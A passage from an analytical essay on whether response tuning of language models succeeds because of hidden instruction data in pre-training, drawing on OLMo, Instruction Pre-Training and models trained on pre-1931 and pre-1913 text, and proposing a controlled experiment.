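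An and colleagues also used OLMo-7B as a check. Its response-tuned version won 37% of its comparisons with the instruction-tuned version, about the same as the average for Gemma-2-2B, whose training data are not public. When the training data included refusals, the response-tuned OLMo refused 68% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, while the instruction-tuned version refused 97%. The 68% is well within the range for the other base models on the same requests, which is from under 50% to 97%. But An and colleagues don't report how often OLMo refused before they added the refusals, or how often it refused harmless requests, so we can't tell from this figure how much it learned from the refusals or how selective it became.

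Response tuning did not work much worse on OLMo than on Llama and Gemma. It should have if hidden instruction data accounted for most of the success with those models, so this is good evidence that response tuning can work without deliberately added instruction data. Such data could still add a few points to the win rate. OLMo differs from the other models in so many ways that comparing win rates can't isolate an effect that small.

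The word "intentionally" leaves open the possibility that OLMo's developers left out every instruction dataset but still collected forum threads and chatbot transcripts. The model came out more than a year after ChatGPT, so its web text may well include some transcripts. Transcripts can't be the only source of refusals, since LLaMA-1-7B refused many harmful requests and its training text predates ChatGPT. Response-tuning that model would test, with little compute, whether transcripts are needed for a model to answer ordinary requests.

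### Why the chat tags don't settle it

An and colleagues also address the concern that the pre-training data might contain text in their chat template, with the same tags. They infer that the data contained no significant amount of such text, because the untuned models rarely answered properly.

This argument is reasonable for that template. Even if only a tiny share of the pre-training text used those tags, a model that had learned the pattern should produce an answer after them, because answers would usually follow them in that text. But a forum page has no such tags, and an instruction dataset can use many other layouts, such as "Question" and "Answer" or a plain paragraph break.

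An and colleagues' prompting experiment suggests that the prompt's layout matters. Untuned models wrote text relevant to the request when given a template with only a query heading and an answer heading, although raters accepted almost none of the same models' answers in the main experiments. Relevance is a lower standard than acceptability, but a model may well fail to answer in one format even though it has learned a good deal about questions and answers in another.

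Response tuning might therefore work partly by teaching the model to link an unfamiliar tag to a layout it already knows. After training on a thousand good responses that follow the assistant tag, a model may treat the tag much as it already treats "Answer:". This would explain why meaningless letters worked nearly as well as "user" and "assistant" in the tags. It would also mean the result depends on the pairs of instructions and answers the model saw during pre-training, even if none of them looked like a chat.

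### Evidence from adding the pairs

Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Pre-Training*, tested the effect of deliberately adding instruction-response pairs to pre-training data. They pre-trained two models at each of two sizes, 500 million and 1.3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on raw web text only and the other on text with pairs added, using the same total number of tokens.

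To make the pairs, they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to read a passage and write tasks about it, with answers. The model wrote roughly five pairs for each of 40 million passages, a fifth of the corpus. The 200 million pairs came to about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 100 billion in the original corpus. The mix also included the examples used to fine-tune the pair-writing model.

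The pairs helped the base models slightly. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the smaller model's score rose from 45.1% to 46.6% and the larger model's from 48.6% to 49.7%.

Cheng and colleagues then instruction-tuned both of the 500-million-parameter models. Before tuning, the model trained without the pairs scored 25.4% on MMLU and the one trained with them scored 25.3%, about the same as guessing on four-option questions. During tuning, the model that had already seen pairs soon scored higher than the other and kept improving. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the pre-training and tuning tasks.

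So exposure to instructions during pre-training may make later tuning more effective without showing in the base model's scores. This weakens the case for treating poor performance before tuning as evidence that the pre-training data contained no instructions and answers.

Cheng and colleagues kept the instructions in the fine-tuning data, so their study doesn't test response tuning. It also can't show whether the added pairs made a model better at writing recipes or letters, because MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions. The model without added pairs still learned from web text, which presumably contained plenty of ordinary questions and answers, so the study compares a model that saw some paired text with one that saw much more.

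### Why newer base models are harder to interpret

In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues already described instruction tuning during pre-training as "becoming common", citing the DeepSeek LLM report and *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt. The problem named in the second title applies directly to response tuning. If one model has practised the kind of task on the test and another hasn't, the difference in their scores doesn't measure how capable they are in general.

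If response tuning works better on a 2026 model than on a 2023 one, the newer model might have learned more from ordinary text about which answers fit which questions, or its developers might have included more instruction data in its pre-training data. The output-space hypothesis predicts an improvement in the first case, but the second could produce the same improvement even if the model learned nothing more from ordinary text. The comparison between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B has the same weakness because their training data are not public.

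The same uncertainty affects the most recent evidence for superficial alignment. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treated pre-training as a single stage in their program-length experiments, so anything a model learned in the last weeks of that stage counts as pre-training. If the data from those weeks included worked solutions in the style of an assistant, a short program might succeed by bringing out what the model learned from something close to instruction tuning. The measurement of program length would still be correct, but it would not show that the model learned the ability from ordinary text.

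Some recent base models behave as if they had learned from assistants. The Qwen model refused nearly all harmful requests, and the Olmo 3 model could reason about a request before answering it. These behaviors are unlikely to come from forum threads alone, though the results don't show which training data was responsible.

A developer could reduce the ambiguity by releasing a copy of the model from just before it added instruction data to the training text. Researchers could then response-tune that copy and the final base model on the same responses. If the final model did much better, the instruction data would be the obvious explanation, although the final model would also have trained on more text of other kinds.

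### Assistants trained on old books

Training a model only on text from before the web is a different kind of control, because that text can't contain chatbot transcripts or instruction datasets. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. The 260 billion tokens came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law, according to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026).

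Talkie can hold a conversation, but its developers had already fine-tuned it on paired instructions and responses. According to Hugging Face's *talkie-1930-13b-it*, they extracted the pairs from etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and guides to letter writing, then used reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge. In a sample that Boing Boing prints, Talkie advises that a gentleman should call no more than once a fortnight in winter and once a month in summer. A good answer on that subject is therefore close to what it was trained to produce.

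Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) provide more useful figures in *A Language Model from 1913*, because they tested models before and after tuning. Their own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's libraries. They tuned one version on 1,030 examples and another on 287,860, then asked each model to explain historical events and give their dates. A language model judged the answers. The table covers events from before each model's cutoff.

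| Model | Further training | Correct information | Correct information and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | None | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1,030 examples | 20.5% | 3.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 287,860 examples | 20.3% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | None | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| Talkie | Pairs, then reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 34.5% |

Training on about a thousand examples more than tripled the share of questions that TypewriterLM answered with correct information, and training on 280 times as many did not raise it further. As with LIMA, most of the knowledge must have come from pre-training. The superficial alignment hypothesis seems to hold, at least for this kind of question, in a model trained on almost no text from the age of chatbots.

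The "almost" is necessary because both models can state a few facts from after their cutoff dates. TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to a periodical that began before 1913 and kept publishing. Its later volumes got into the training data because the library gave one date for the whole series. Talkie named the American president of 1936. These leaks matter for historical research, but stray library volumes are unlikely to contain conversations with an assistant.

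Old books contain questions and answers. TypewriterLM's corpus includes court proceedings, parliamentary debates and a small collection of English dialogues. Luo and colleagues drew some of their conversational training examples from literary dialogues and from catechisms, which teach religion through questions and answers. Talkie's developers found enough material in old reference works to build a fine-tuning dataset. Going back a century removes chatbot transcripts and deliberate instruction data, but it leaves the source that An and colleagues suggested.

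The old-text models are also weak assistants. On the IFEval prompts that suit a historical model, Talkie met 22.6% of the individual requirements and GPT-1900, a smaller model trained on text from before 1900, met 15.4%. TypewriterLM's results did not differ significantly from GPT-1900's. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' model with no pre-training reached 26.6% on the full test. The old-text models may never have learned to follow exact requests, or they may just be poor models. TypewriterLM scores 36.1% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, scores 48.8%. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of the questions in an older style, TypewriterLM's score rose and GPT-2 XL's fell, so some of the gap comes from the modern wording.

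To make the larger dataset, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the 1913 model on 1,000 pairs in reverse, so that it read a response and wrote the instruction. It could then propose instructions for many other passages. In the probability argument for response tuning, this task corresponds to the p(x | y) term of Bayes' rule, the probability of an instruction given a response, which idealised response tuning takes unchanged from the base model. The base model needed examples before it could write such instructions, and a judge later removed incoherent pairs, so this is only a hint that a model learns from old text how responses relate to instructions.

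### The experiment that would decide it

The cleanest test would be to pre-train two models on the same amount of text, with question-and-answer material in only one corpus. The text replacing that material in the other corpus would have to cover the same subjects, or the second model might do worse only because its training text contained less information about them. Researchers would then make a response-tuned and an instruction-tuned version of each model, and compare how far each response-tuned version fell short of its instruction-tuned counterpart.

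Suppose the response-tuned version won 43% of its comparisons with its twin when the pre-training corpus included questions and answers. If it also won about 43% without them, the model must learn to match responses to requests from text in general, such as headings and the sections that follow them. If it won only 15%, response tuning would depend on having questions paired with answers in the pre-training corpus. A third corpus with deliberately added instruction data would show how much adding such data inflates the win rate.

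The hard part would be removing the paired text. A filter could find forum pages and lists of frequently asked questions, but dialogue in novels also contains questions and answers, and textbooks contain problems followed by solutions. The filtered model would therefore still have seen some pairs, though fewer. Model size would also matter, because a model small enough to train cheaply might give poor answers after any kind of tuning.

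No published study seems to have done this. Cheng and colleagues varied the paired text but did not try response tuning, and the models pre-trained on old text became assistants by training on instruction-response pairs. The closest affordable substitute would use TypewriterLM, which Luo and colleagues have released with its training data. One could delete the instructions from the 1,030 examples, train on the responses alone, and compare the result with the released version on the 376 AlpacaEval requests that Luo and colleagues judged suitable for a historical model. Claude wrote the instructions for most of the 1,030 examples, so deleting them would also remove one way that a modern assistant influenced the training.

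If the response-tuned model answered the requests well, neither chatbot transcripts nor deliberate instruction data could be necessary. A failure would be harder to interpret, because it could come from the lack of such data or from the model's other weaknesses. Comparing it with a modern model of similar size and design would help to separate these explanations. Hugging Face has a page, *talkie web 13b base hf*, for a companion to Talkie with the same number of parameters. If its developers trained it in the same way on web text, as its name suggests, response-tuning both it and the 1930 model would show how much the web contributes. The two models would still differ in far more than the number of questions and answers they had read.
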